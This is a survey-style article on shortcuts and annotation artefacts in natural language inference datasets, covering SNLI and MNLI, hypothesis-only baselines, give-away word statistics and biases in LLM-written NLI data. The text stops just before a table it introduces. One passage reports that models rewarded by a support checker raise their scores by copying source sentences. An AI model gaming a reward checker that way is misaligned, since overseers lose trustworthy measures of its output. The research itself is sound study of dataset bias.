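# Shortcuts in machine-generated training data and the out-of-domain robustness of natural language inference models

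## Natural language inference, its training data and the shortcuts in it

Natural language inference (NLI), also called "recognizing textual entailment", is the task of deciding how one short text, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. Assuming the premise is true, the label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from it, contradiction if the hypothesis conflicts with it, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Researchers have used the task since the 2000s to measure how well computer programs understand sentences. People now also use NLI programs in practice, mostly to check whether text from a language model agrees with its source. Language models also write more and more of the training data for these programs. A program might therefore learn the writing model's biases along with the task, and a good score on similar data might hide this.

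The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise doesn't mention a stick or the dogs' age. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because dogs can't run and sit at the same time.

"Follows" here means what an ordinary reader would accept, using common knowledge, and this loose definition makes some pairs hard to label. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, and are neutral if they may describe different ones. Assuming that every pair describes a single event doesn't help much, because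 a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch.

### How crowd workers wrote the standard datasets

Bowman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by tying both sentences to one photograph. For their dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), they hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a caption from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photos, but not the photo. The worker then used the caption and general knowledge to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The dog example above is the worked example from their instructions.

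About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. Earlier hand-labelled sets from the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges had fewer than a thousand examples each, far too few to train a neural network. For about a tenth of the SNLI pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and at least three of the five workers agreed on 98% of these pairs. The labels are therefore mostly sound, and the dataset's weakness is in its wording.

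SNLI's premises are captions, which describe visible scenes, so it has few examples about time, belief or obligation. To address this, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), a set of 433,000 pairs, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its premises come from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides, telephone conversations, fundraising letters and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The hypotheses were collected the same way as SNLI's. Workers read a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five, and the "mismatched" test set draws on the other five.

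### The habits this way of writing invites

Workers who must write three sentences for each of many captions soon find quick ways to do it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates three of these habits with one SNLI premise: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) describes the same three habits and gives another pair for each.

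| Label | Habit | Hypothesis for the bamboo seller | Another pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Generalise | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | A dog runs in a field → An animal is outside |
| Neutral | Add a purpose | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Guy on his dirt bike doing tricks → The man is practicing for BMX |
| Contradiction | Negate | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | A boy in a large pool → Nobody is in a pool |

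Each habit is close to the easiest way to follow the instruction. Dropping detail gives a safe entailment, because a vaguer statement must be true if the detailed one is. Captions rarely state anyone's motives, so adding one gives a plausible sentence that the caption neither confirms nor rules out. The fastest way to write a false sentence is to put "not" or "nobody" into a true one.

Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the worked example also primed the workers. It contains "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick", and all three kinds of wording recur in SNLI. Priming is plausible for entailment and neutral, but it can't explain the negations, because the example's contradiction, which puts the pets on the couch, has none. MNLI's workers saw different examples and also wrote negations. For a telephone premise in which someone noticed a thing and it was really funny,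 one worker wrote "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all." Asking for a definitely false sentence is probably enough by itself to make workers write negations.

An annotation artefact is a pattern of this kind that comes from how people wrote the dataset and lets a model predict the label without the intended reasoning. A give-away word is one whose presence in the hypothesis strongly predicts one label, as "nobody" predicts contradiction. Artefacts can occur even when every pair is labelled correctly. For example, the bamboo seller who takes no money does contradict the premise. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the fault lies in the distribution of the examples, and they detected it with a hypothesis-only classifier, a model that never sees the premise.

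The number of writers also matters. MNLI had 387, who wrote more than a thousand pairs each on average. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, warn that a few prolific workers often write most of a dataset, so their personal phrasing can become a clue to the label. A dataset generated by a single language model is the extreme case, because every pair comes from the same source.

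### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution without performing the intended task. One example is predicting contradiction whenever a negation word appears. Another is the lexical overlap heuristic, which predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) illustrates it with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge," for which the rule correctly predicts entailment. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge," the rule still predicts entailment, which is now wrong. MNLI's training set contains 2,158 pairs that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it.

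*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example, in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures well when the shapes were in their usual corners, but performed at chance when they were moved. It had learned location instead of shape. Both matched the labels in the training data, so the data did not show which one the network was meant to learn.

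In NLI, test data are in-domain if they come from the same collection process as the training data, and out-of-domain if they come from another one. The usual practice is to collect one big dataset and set aside a random part for testing, which makes the test in-domain by construction. Suppose a shortcut and the intended rule disagree on 1% of the pairs in a collection. A random test set of 10,000 pairs then contains about 100 on which they part ways. A model that follows the shortcut everywhere scores 99%, and nobody suspects anything. A bigger test set measures the same missing point more precisely, which is no help. Now test the model on a collection where the two rules disagree on half the pairs, and it drops to 50%. (The numbers are invented. Real shortcuts cover only some pairs, and a real model mixes several of them with some genuine skill.)

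Each SNLI caption appears in only one of the training, development and test sets. This prevents a model from gaining by memorizing a premise, but the workers' habits still appear in both the training and test data. MNLI's mismatched test set goes further, since its genres are absent from the training set. But its hypotheses come from the same pool of workers, following the same three-part instruction, so it is still in-domain by the definition above. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test examples.

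Besides plain out-of-domain data, there are two kinds of stronger test. Challenge sets such as HANS are built so that a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. Adversarial test sets such as Adversarial NLI contain examples selected because particular models got them wrong. Robustness means the accuracy a model keeps on all three kinds of test.

### Encoder classifiers and generative models

Almost every NLI model starts as a general language model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set this pattern in *BERT*. They pre-trained a network, also called BERT, on books and English Wikipedia by hiding 15% of the word pieces and having the network predict them. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task, and can change all the network's parameters.

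For NLI, the input is one sequence, with a marker at the front and a separator between the premise and the hypothesis. The network turns the marker into a vector *c* that summarises the pair. In the smaller BERT, *c* is a list of 768 numbers. A new layer *W*, with one row of weights per label, turns *c* into three scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training lowers the loss, −log *p*(correct label). The new layer adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to the 110 million already in the smaller BERT.

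The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the right label. If the word "not" is enough to raise that probability, the loss falls just as it would if the network had compared the meanings of the sentences. McCoy and colleagues argue more generally that when shallow rules usually give correct outputs, training does little to make a model learn anything better.

BERT is an encoder, in which each word's representation draws on the words to its left and right. RoBERTa scaled up BERT's training, and DeBERTa changed how the network relates words to each other. Encoders classify text well but are poor at writing it. Generative models such as GPT and Llama are mostly decoders, in which each word's representation draws only on the text to its left, and they train by predicting the next word. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built pairs of models that differ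 only in the direction of attention and the training objective. They also report that the smaller BERT had 90 million downloads in March 2025, so encoders are still widely used. A third type, T5, reads the input with an encoder and writes the label as text with a decoder.

A generative model can do NLI in several ways. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, prompt models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with a few solved examples or none. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write "1" for entailment and "0" for anything else. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) adds a BERT-style classification layer to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

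The evidence on shortcuts comes from all these types of model, and a finding about one may not hold for another. A Llama model has more parameters than BERT and was trained on far more text, so it may resist a shortcut that BERT would learn from the same pairs. A model that is only prompted has no fine-tuning set to learn a shortcut from, although its earlier training may have included NLI pairs.

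### What NLI models do now

NLI models are mainly used to check whether a source document supports a generated text. The document is the premise, a statement from the text is the hypothesis, and any label other than entailment suggests that the statement may be unsupported. *TRUE* (2022) collected 11 datasets that include human judgments of factual consistency and recommended large NLI models as one of two starting points for such checks.

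*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a recent version called HallDetect. A language model splits a response into single claims. The program cuts the source into at most 31 pieces of five different sizes, and a DeBERTa classifier with 435 million parameters compares every claim with every piece. A claim's score is its highest entailment probability across the pieces minus its highest contradiction probability. A clearly negative score means that the source contradicts the claim, and a score near zero means that the source doesn't mention it. One contradicted claim is enough to flag the whole response. *HalluScan* (2026) uses a DeBERTa classifier fine-tuned on MNLI and averages over the claims instead, so one bad claim among twenty has little effect on the result.

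Oukelmoun and colleagues cite cost, speed and reproducibility as reasons for using such small models when much larger ones can act as judges. *MuninAI* (2026), a system that research groups run on their own machines, keeps its checker local because sending queries and answers to an outside service would take private data off-site. *Faithful by Design* (2026) uses an entailment score as its main automatic measure for summaries of clinical trials, but concedes that the score does not reliably catch plausible claims unrelated to the source.

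NLI models can also guide text generation. Harary and colleagues use theirs to penalise unsupported words during generation, and describe earlier work that used entailment scores to choose between candidate outputs or as a reward in training. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models trained with a support checker's verdicts as the reward raise their scores by copying sentences from the source instead of writing their own.

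A shortcut in the checker matters in all these settings. If the checker follows the lexical overlap heuristic, a summary can reverse who paid whom and still pass. Machine-written data is already used to train these tools. For example, the training sets for HallDetect's classifier include WANLI, which crowd workers and a language model produced together.

### From generator to test

The generator is the language model that writes or labels training data. Synthetic data are examples that the generator writes wholly or mostly, and the trained model is the model fine-tuned on them. Inheritance occurs when a bias or shortcut passes from the generator to the trained model through the data. Testing the trained model shows which biases or shortcuts it inherited.

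In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used one language model to write premises in 38 domains, from legal documents to recipes. A second, which they had tuned on MNLI, wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise, for 684,929 examples in total. They trained T5 models of several sizes and tested them on the TRUE collection, which played no part in generating the data. The second generator learned to write hypotheses from those of MNLI's crowd workers, so it may have picked up their habits too. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, the generator and the trained model start from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model and learn from MNLI, and the tests are MNLI and HANS.

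A model trained on generated data may not inherit a shortcut from the generator. The generator may not produce the pattern behind the shortcut, or may produce it without associating it with one label. Even if the pattern does predict a label, the trained model may learn a better way to classify the pairs. If the model does inherit the shortcut, the test may not reveal it. When the same generator also wrote the test pairs, the model will score well partly because of the shortcut.

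## How give-aways are found in a dataset

The simplest way to look for give-aways is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so without the premise the classifier should do no better than always predicting the most common label. If it does better, the hypotheses contain information about the labels.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the test into four steps: choosing the part of the input to keep (here, the hypothesis), deleting everything else from the training and test examples, training a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and measuring its accuracy on the reduced test set. The new model is needed because an existing NLI model was not trained on inputs without a premise, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring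 and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. Blanking out the premises for an existing model would be quicker, but its answers might reflect the unusual input rather than any clue in the hypothesis.

The classifier can be simple. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats text as a bag of words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always guessing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. The two MNLI scores are close even though the mismatched genres are absent from the training data, so most of what fastText learned came from the workers rather than the genres.

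Stronger hypothesis-only classifiers score somewhat higher. Feng and colleagues got 70.1% on SNLI with BERT, and Elazar and colleagues got 61.7% on MNLI with a T5 model. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, as its hypothesis-only classifier. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels.

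The length of a hypothesis can also give away its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with at most 5 are entailments.

### Ten datasets

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network that predates BERT. The table gives percent accuracy on the development set for MNLI and on the test set for the rest.

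| Dataset | Where the pairs come from | Pairs | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Conversion from another task | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | Conversion from another task | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
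| SciTail | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | Conversion from another task | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The proportional gains were largest where workers wrote the hypotheses, which fits the habits described in the previous section. Accuracy was double the baseline on SNLI and more than 50% higher on MNLI, but only about a third higher on SPR. On the other four datasets, the classifier gave the most common label every time. These are the four smallest datasets, and a network that sees a few thousand examples may not learn which words tend to go with which label.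 It may have missed give-aways in SICK, since Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation, word overlap and similar features predicted that dataset's labels well.

A high score can also have different causes. FN+ contains many broken sentences, because a program made its negative examples by swapping in a word that doesn't fit, as in "That is the way the system creations." The classifier had apparently learned to spot bad grammar. When Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the dataset's hypotheses, 88% of those the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

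SPR's hypotheses state properties of things mentioned in the premise, such as whether they were sentient. Given only the hypotheses, the classifier correctly accepted "Mr. Falls was sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient." It scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models given both sentences was 80.6%. That campaigns aren't sentient is a fact about the world, and Poliak and colleagues hesitate to call relying on such facts a fault. Still, the result means that most of SPR's pairs don't test inference from a premise.

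### Give-away words and their frequency

To find the words behind a score, Poliak and colleagues count how often each word occurs with each label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) measures p, the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, in about a third of SNLI, as a baseline for an audit of machine-written hypotheses. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, 84% of them labeled contradiction. "Balances" occurs 11 times, 82% of them labeled entailment. By p alone, the two words look almost equally suspicious, although "balances" is much rarer.

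Ranking words by p, the proportion of a word's occurrences that have a given label, is very unreliable for rare words, because every word that occurs once has a p of 1. Gururangan and colleagues rank words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label). Since SNLI's three labels are about equally common, this gives the same order as p and has the same problem. Researchers work around it with rules of thumb. Poliak and colleagues drop words that occur fewer than five times and sort the rest by frequency. Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to each of a word's three label counts before computing anything, which lowers p from 0.82 to 0.35 for the rare word "balances" but only from 0.84 to 0.77 for the more common "sleeping".

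Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replace these rules with a significance test. If a word had no connection with the label, each of its *n* occurrences would fall on a given label with probability 1/3. The test measures how far the observed p lies from 1/3, in units of the spread that chance alone would produce:

z = (p − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3) / n)

For "sleeping" this is 0.507 / 0.0113, or about 45. For "balances" it is 0.487 / 0.142, or about 3.4.

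A z of 3.4 would usually count as strong evidence, but Gardner and colleagues test 28,000 words. The probability that at least 9 of a word's 11 occurrences fall on a given label by chance is 1 in 729. (The normal approximation behind z gives about 1 in 3,000, because it is inaccurate for such a small *n*.) If all 28,000 words occurred 11 times, chance alone would make about 38 of them at least as skewed toward that label as "balances". Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which requires a z of about 5, so "balances" does not pass. With the same p it would need about 24 occurrences, whereas a word that occurs 10,000 times passes with a p of only 0.36.

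A frequent give-away also helps a model label more examples correctly than a rare one. In that third of SNLI, the rule "sleeping means contradiction" is right about 1,470 times, and the rule for "balances" is right 9 times. In *No More Distractions*, Chen (2024) found that "sleeping" had the highest z of any word in the whole training set, about 80. That is close to the value expected from the smaller sample, since tripling the data should multiply z by √3.

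The test flags some words that people would be unlikely to pick by eye. The two highest scores for neutral belong to "for" and "to", which are common words only mildly associated with that label. Gardner and colleagues checked whether such associations affect a trained model by feeding single words to ALBERT, another relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. The 50 words with the highest z for a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 words with the lowest. They admit that one-word inputs are very unnatural. Chen's small study used ordinary test pairs and found a similar pattern. A small ELECTRA model that saw both sentences was right on 98% of pairs containing "sleeping" when the label was contradiction and on 85% when it wasn't. For "friends", which is associated with neutral, the figures were 96% and 71%.

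Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't remove a give-away. Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model of a biased writer and a task with two labels. Suppose a word belongs equally with both labels, but the writer discards a fraction *r* of the pairs in which it appears with the second one. The first label's share of the remaining pairs that contain the word, p, is then 1 / (2 − r). If r is 1/2, p is 2/3 whether the dataset has a thousand pairs or a million, but z increases with the size of the dataset.

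### Is every such correlation a fault?

Gardner and colleagues also make the stronger claim that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. Most film reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. On this view, the correlation is a fact about how people write reviews, and a dataset meant to test understanding should not contain it.

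Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this lumps together two kinds of word. Take the sentence "the pizza was amazing", in a dataset where both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive reviews. A reviewer could easily dislike pizza but would hardly use "amazing" as an insult. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" flips it. Whether a word predicts the label across the dataset is therefore a separate question from whether changing the word changes the label.

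Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that whether a word predicts the label and whether it affects the label are separate questions. "Pizza" predicts the label without affecting it. To see how the opposite can happen, suppose, using invented percentages, that 90% of positive reviews contain "is great" and the rest "isn't awful", while 90% of negative reviews contain "isn't great" and the rest "is awful". "Great" then appears in 90% of both kinds, so it doesn't predict the label, yet swapping it for "awful" would reverse the meaning of any review that contains it. For no word in the toy grammar to predict the label, negation must occur in exactly half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, and people must like all foods equally. Real text is never that balanced, so with enough data, the test of Gardner and colleagues would flag almost every word.

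The objection shows that not every correlation the test finds is a give-away, but the test still produces a useful list of candidates. Someone who knows the task then has to check each one. For NLI, it is more useful to ask whether the correlation would hold in other data than whether changing the word changes the label, because changing "sleeping", "not" or almost any content word in a hypothesis can change the label. "Sleeping" is correlated with contradiction in SNLI because photographs mostly show people doing things. That correlation probably wouldn't hold in a collection of bedtime stories.

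Negation is an awkward case because it was largely what made researchers worry about spurious correlations in language, yet Eisenstein concedes that neither question explains why it deserves more suspicion than an adjective. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that words like this, on which the label really depends, are the more common kind in language tasks. A model can't predict the label correctly without them, so *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too much balancing throws away meaningful signal.

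### A high score and the full model

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the dataset contains clues, but not that a model trained on both sentences uses them. Researchers have often conflated the two claims.

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText got right without the premise, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But a model that used only fastText's clues would get every hard example wrong, as fastText did, so the model that scored 72.7% must have used a great deal of other information, most likely from the premise. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Xin and colleagues, 2020) instead counts an example as hard if its label is the opposite of what its give-away phrases indicate.

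Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether models use the premise. They took SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl is walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she is on the ox's back in the middle of the Sahara. A model that ignores the premise must give the same label as before, which is now wrong.

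A RoBERTa that had trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, and scored 91% on the ordinary test set, got these results on the 300 edited pairs:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The model scored 75% or 76% on another 300 edits from a related task. So it does use the premise, and Srikanth and Rudinger call hypothesis-only scores "agnostic warning signs". Their title overstates this, though. The model averaged 73% over the six kinds of SNLI edit, 18 points below its score on the ordinary test, and it was wrong more than half the time when a neutral pair became an entailment. It still tends towards the old label, most likely because of the wording of the hypothesis.

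Elazar and colleagues ran a version that took less work, on a much larger scale. They replaced each premise with one from a random other pair, which nearly always makes the correct label neutral, and counted how often a model changed an earlier prediction of entailment or contradiction. The result depended mostly on the training dataset. Models trained on RTE, an older and much smaller NLI dataset, changed their predictions 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 47% to 82% for models trained on MNLI. In the remaining cases, the models kept their original prediction even though the new premise was unrelated to the hypothesis.

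Prompted models had the same problem. GPT-3 changed its MNLI prediction 93% of the time with no solved examples in the prompt and 62% of the time with three per label, while its standard accuracy rose.

The hypothesis-only score only partly predicts whether a model uses both parts of the input. Across the four tasks that Elazar and colleagues studied, models mostly used both parts when the score was low, but results were mixed when it was high. Reading-comprehension models used both parts more than 95% of the time, even though one part alone predicted the answer very well. A high score is therefore a good reason to test the full model, but it is a poor substitute for that test.

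The random-premise test doesn't detect the lexical overlap heuristic. A model that follows this heuristic passes easily, because two random sentences share few words. The test also doesn't work on SNLI, where so many captions mention a man or a woman that the swapped pair often seems to describe the same person. Only 70% of the swapped pairs that Elazar and colleagues checked were really neutral.

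### What a low score leaves open

A low score shows only that one classifier, with the training data it had, could not predict the labels from the hypotheses. People often take it as proof that the dataset has no give-aways, and Feng and colleagues built two datasets to show that this is a mistake.

The first dataset contains three copies of every SNLI pair, one with each label, and replaces the premise with the label itself. Every hypothesis now occurs equally often with all three labels, so no hypothesis-only model can beat chance. A model that also sees the premise can read the answer there. A premise-only test would catch this, so the second dataset splits the label between the two sentences by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. For instance, A with B means entailment, A with D means neutral, and A with F means contradiction. The other combinations follow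 the same scheme, so neither code word alone predicts the label. A model that sees both can score 100% from the code words, without understanding the sentences.

SNLI, a real dataset, contains a milder form of this problem. Feng and colleagues gave their hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the model now solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone but contradiction once "camera" was added, apparently because children in front of cameras usually smile in SNLI's captions.

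A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect shortcuts that depend on the premise, because it isn't given the premise. The most important of these shortcuts is the lexical overlap heuristic. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

Some recent papers still treat a low hypothesis-only score as a sign that a dataset is free of give-aways. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that a model has to reason over both sentences. That doesn't follow, for the reason Feng and colleagues give. The scores are also weaker evidence than they look. They are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, from two large chat models. A model that always answers "neutral" gets an average F1 of 17% on three equally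 common labels, so a score below 33.3% doesn't necessarily mean the model did worse than guessing. The models also had no chance to learn the dataset's give-aways unless they were first trained on its hypotheses.

### Automated searches for shortcuts

Researchers can count longer units as well as single words. Román Jaimes counts word pairs in SNLI and finds that "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions. But counting finds only the patterns that somebody thought to count, and a pattern such as "the hypothesis repeats most of the premise" needs a different approach.

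In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to generate candidate surface patterns. The model processes 5,000 MNLI pairs in batches, without their labels, and generates a line of code for each pattern that checks whether a pair matches it. The program repairs faulty code and merges near-duplicates. It then splits the data in two and keeps a pattern only if it is significantly associated with one label in both halves. Ten patterns remained, including three versions of lexical overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and a length pattern for neutral.

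Up to this point the method measures correlation, as the word counts do. The next stage tests whether a given model uses the pattern. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, makes a small edit that removes the pattern but keeps the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. If the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern by more than 3 percentage points, and the drop is statistically significant, the pattern counts as a shortcut the classifier uses. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) runs a similar test on automatic judges that look for the error in an AI agent's record of its actions. It moves a suspected cue without moving the error and tests whether the judge's answer changes.

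BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, so two encoders trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts. The three patterns that only BERT used all predict contradiction. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplies the odds of contradiction by ten. This may be because such pairs usually do contradict each other, so a model can get them right by comparing the sentences.

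On film reviews, the search found words that strongly predicted the label, and the check found that BERT depended on none of the 13 it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the check works, because sentiment words are central to the task. But the result shows only that BERT doesn't depend on any single one of these words, since an edit that removes "amazing" and keeps the review positive must leave other praise in place or add some.

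In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. When several patterns occur in one pair, the program removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. The search misses patterns of topic or style, which no line of code can express.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to search for give-aways without code. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal representation of a text into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often name these features. The method looks for features that occur together unusually often even though their names have little in common. To test it, the researchers planted odd correlations in a text collection, such as Croatian texts full of emojis, and the method recovered them. They also gave a language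 model the same texts in batches of 1,000 and asked it to list correlations. It found the planted ones in some shuffles of the data and missed them in others.

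## How language models write inference data, and the give-aways they leave

The simplest way to have a language model write NLI data is to give it the instructions that crowd workers received. The label is then far easier to guess from the hypothesis alone than when people write the hypotheses. Researchers have had better results by showing a model hard examples to imitate and having people label what it writes. Others have trained a model on an existing dataset to write both the hypothesis and the label, but they published no check for give-aways.

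### SNLI's instructions, given to language models

Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral Instruct, and Google's PaLM 2. Each prompt included the original text word for word, with its example of a caption about two dogs in a field and three sample captions for it. It then specified a machine-readable answer format and repeated the example in that format, so every sample caption appeared twice. Each prompt ended with one SNLI premise, and the model wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label.

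Each model wrote 133,629 training pairs from a third of SNLI's training premises. Proebsting and Poliak read 300 pairs from each set to check the labels. They agreed with only 77% of PaLM 2's labels and dropped that model.

| Writer | All labels | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 93% | 87% | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-2 | 90% | 73% | 98% | 98% |
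| Mistral | 84% | 70% | 91% | 90% |

GPT-4's labels were about as good as crowd workers'. All the writers did worst on entailment, and more than a quarter of the hypotheses that Llama-2 and Mistral wrote as entailments didn't follow from their premises.

SNLI is public, so the models might have memorised it. However, the generated and human hypotheses for the same premise and label had few words in common. Their average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sentences, was between 0.19 and 0.22 for the three remaining models. Proebsting and Poliak also looked through thousands of examples and found different content, not paraphrases. The models wrote new sentences, although they may still have picked up SNLI's style.

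### What the hypotheses gave away

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the full results of the hypothesis-only test. Proebsting and Poliak trained a separate BERT classifier on each writer's hypotheses and tested each classifier on all four sets.

| Training hypotheses | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
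|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

When trained and tested on data from the same writer, the classifier scored 86% to 96% for the language models and 72% for SNLI's workers. Although it never saw the premise, it matched the language models' labels about as often as did two researchers who read both sentences (see the previous table). On SNLI, the researchers were 21 points ahead.

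The classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on SNLI's own, while the one trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored only 65% on SNLI. This is probably because GPT-4 follows a few of the habits of SNLI's crowd workers much more consistently than the workers did. A classifier trained on SNLI learns those habits along with many others, but one trained on GPT-4's data learns little else, so it does worse on SNLI, where the workers often did something different.

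Proebsting and Poliak also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from individual words, and restricted them to the most informative words in each set. With only ten words, the classifiers for all three language models passed 60% accuracy, while the one for SNLI barely beat the baseline of always giving the most common label. The next table shows, for each writer and label, the most frequent word that goes with that label at least 80% of the time. The brackets give the exact percentage and the number of times the word occurs.

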